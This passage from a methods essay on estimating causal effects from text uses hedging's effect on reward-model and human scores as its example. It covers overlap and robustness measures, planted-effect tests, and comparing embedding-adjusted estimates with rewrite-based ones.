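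Lin and colleagues tried the measures on about 5,000 Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, tirzepatide and semaglutide. The treatment was which drug the writer took, and the outcome was whether the writer lost more than 5% of their starting weight. A clinical trial provided the benchmark, although its participants had type 2 diabetes and may have differed from the Reddit users. The posts mention the drugs by name, so an embedding can reveal the treatment, just as it can reveal whether a text hedges.

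The researchers adjusted for the posts using several representations, from word-category counts to embeddings. Every 95% interval included both the benchmark effect and zero, so the estimates alone couldn't show which representation was best. The overlap measure did distinguish them, and it was far worse for MPNet embeddings than for any other representation, even though BERT and RoBERTa embeddings have the same number of entries. Compressing the MPNet and RoBERTa embeddings to 200 entries moved both estimates into the benchmark's confidence interval.

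The highest robustness values came from SenteCon-Empath, which scores a text on a fixed set of word categories with the help of a language model, and from seven health attributes extracted by GPT-3.5. SenteCon-Empath's estimate was also the closest to the benchmark. To judge whether its robustness value was high enough, Lin and colleagues removed relevant categories, such as exercise, and measured the loss in explanatory power. They also hid the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Missing information as important as what they removed or hid would not have reversed the sign of the estimate. This check doesn't account for sampling error, though, and the interval for the estimate includes zero.

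Some of the overlap estimates were negative, including the one for the compressed RoBERTa embedding. The true value, ν², is an average of squares and can't be negative, but its estimate can be, because the estimator subtracts one noisy quantity from another. Lin and colleagues suspect noise caused these negative estimates, but warn that negative values can also indicate a severe lack of overlap. A negative estimate has no real square root, so it can't give a meaningful robustness value, and an analyst shouldn't take it as a sign of excellent overlap.

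The measures can also show when a representation has become too detailed. In a simulation with Amazon reviews, where the treatment was internet slang, the researchers added word categories to the adjustment one at a time. The robustness value held steady up to six categories, then fell sharply as the estimate began to move away from the true effect. An analyst could likewise add the main components of an embedding one at a time and look for a sudden rise in ν².

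The bias bound covers only bias from information missing from the representation. It does not reflect the bias that arises when the representation contains the path by which hedging affects the score. For example, a reward model's own final vector predicts its scores perfectly, so σ and the bound are both zero. The adjusted effect is also zero, and it appears unbiased whatever the real effect is.

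### Planting a known effect

An analyst can measure shrinkage by adding an effect of known size to the data, for example by subtracting 0.5 from the score of every hedged response, and then repeating the whole analysis, including any training. The estimate should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.1, the method is losing 80% of the added effect and probably much of any real one.

The table shows the results of this *planted-effect test* on the 1,000 responses, where the true effect is −1. The second row is for a ridge regression that includes an exact copy of the hedge label. The last row assumes that the hedge label is not a linear function of the reward model's vector.

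| Adjustment | Original estimate | After planting −0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Difficulty and a copy of the label, with ridge penalty | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| None | −3.4 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Reward model's own vector | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The test correctly flags the ridge regression, which recovers only half of the planted effect. But the raw difference passes despite its large bias, because confounding adds the same error before and after planting.

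The reward model's vector also passes the planted-effect test, although adjusting for it removes the entire real effect. The real effect reaches the score by changing the vector, but the planted effect is added directly to the score. The score is then a weighted sum of the vector's entries minus 0.5 for hedged responses, so the regression recovers the −0.5 exactly.

A different planted effect can expose this failure. The analyst lowers each score in proportion to how far the response's vector lies along the hedging direction, rather than by the hedge label, and scales the change so that adding a typical hedge lowers the score by 0.5 points. The new scores are still a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so the estimate stays at zero and the method fails to detect the planted effect. The analyst needs edited pairs of responses to find the direction and the scale.

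For yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst can change some at random. In the complaint data, about half of the hedged complaints got a timely response. Relabelling a tenth of those timely responses as late would lower the rate from 50% to 45%, so the estimate should fall by 0.05. If it hardly moved, the masking estimate of −0.006 would be poor evidence of a null. The same approach works for preference data if the analyst reverses some of the choices in which a hedged response beat an unhedged one. Neural networks give slightly different results each time they are trained, so the test should average several runs.

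The planted effect is added after the complaints have been paired, so it can't reveal an effect that the pairing removed. It also can't reveal errors in the hedge label, because it is based on that label. But such errors are unlikely to matter much here. By Pryzant and colleagues' formula, error rates of 10% and 20% would turn a true effect of about −0.009 into the estimate of −0.006.

Detecting leftover confounding requires data in which the confounding is also known. Dawoud and El-Shamy (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, simulated 2,000 freelancers for whom a training course raised monthly earnings by $557. More able people were more likely to take the course, and their written profiles reflected their ability. The raw difference in earnings between those who took the course and those who didn't was $1,156. Double machine learning with embeddings of the profiles estimated the effect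 at $690 with decision trees and $615 with a neural network.

Here the treatment was not part of the text, so the embedding could not encode it the way it can encode a hedge. But estimates from the same embedding still differed by $75 depending on the learning method. Across ten runs, the tree-based estimates were consistently about 20% too high, while the neural network's estimates varied more but were closer to the truth on average. Consistency across runs is therefore not evidence that an estimate is right.

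### Agreement with rewrites

Reward models allow a stronger check. The analyst can estimate the effect of hedging from logged scores by adjustment, then rewrite the same responses with and without hedges and score the rewrites. If rewriting gives an effect of −1 and adjustment gives −0.1, the adjustment has probably absorbed the effect. If adjustment gives −3.4 instead, confounding remains. If the effect is truly null, both estimates should be near zero, with intervals narrow enough to exclude effects that would matter.

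The two estimates must refer to the same effect:

- **Responses.** The TI estimator measures the effect on hedged responses, so the matching figure from RATE, the double-rewrite method, is its ATT. If some rewrites fail the quality checks, both estimates should leave out those responses.
- **Treatment.** The rewriter should add and remove the kinds of hedge that the label counts. A rewriter that adds "I'm not entirely sure" tests a stronger treatment than a log full of "probably".
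- **What stays fixed.** An embedding may hold length fixed, while a hedged rewrite is usually longer. Comparing the hedged rewrite with a neutral placebo of the same length removes this difference.

Estimates based on rewrites can also be wrong, as both *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) and *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) acknowledge. But a rewriter's side effects and an embedding's lack of overlap are different problems, so they are unlikely to produce the same error. Agreement between a rewrite-based estimate and an embedding-adjusted one is therefore better evidence than agreement between two adjusted estimates that use the same text representation.

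No published study appears to have made this comparison for hedging. Reber and colleagues compared their rewrite estimates with raw differences, not with adjusted estimates. Tierney and colleagues came closer. They tested adjustment methods on data built from their experiment with human-edited texts, but the treatment was intellectual humility and the outcomes were simulated. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model's preference for a chosen response changes when a rewrite alters only its style. It uses the absolute size of the change, so it can't distinguish a feature that raises scores from one that lowers them.

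The comparison would need little new data, since the analyst can score as many rewrites as necessary. If a method passes, the analyst could then apply it to human ratings of the same responses, using the same hedge labels and embeddings. Passing would not rule out confounders that affect only human ratings, such as the rater's expertise.

Checking the human estimate directly requires a fairly small number of new ratings of the rewritten texts. Suppose different people rate the hedged and unhedged versions of 400 responses, with one rating per version, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point around each text's average. If the effect is similar across responses, its standard error is √2/√400, or about 0.07. The 95% interval is then about ±0.14, which is narrow enough to tell a half-point penalty from no effect.
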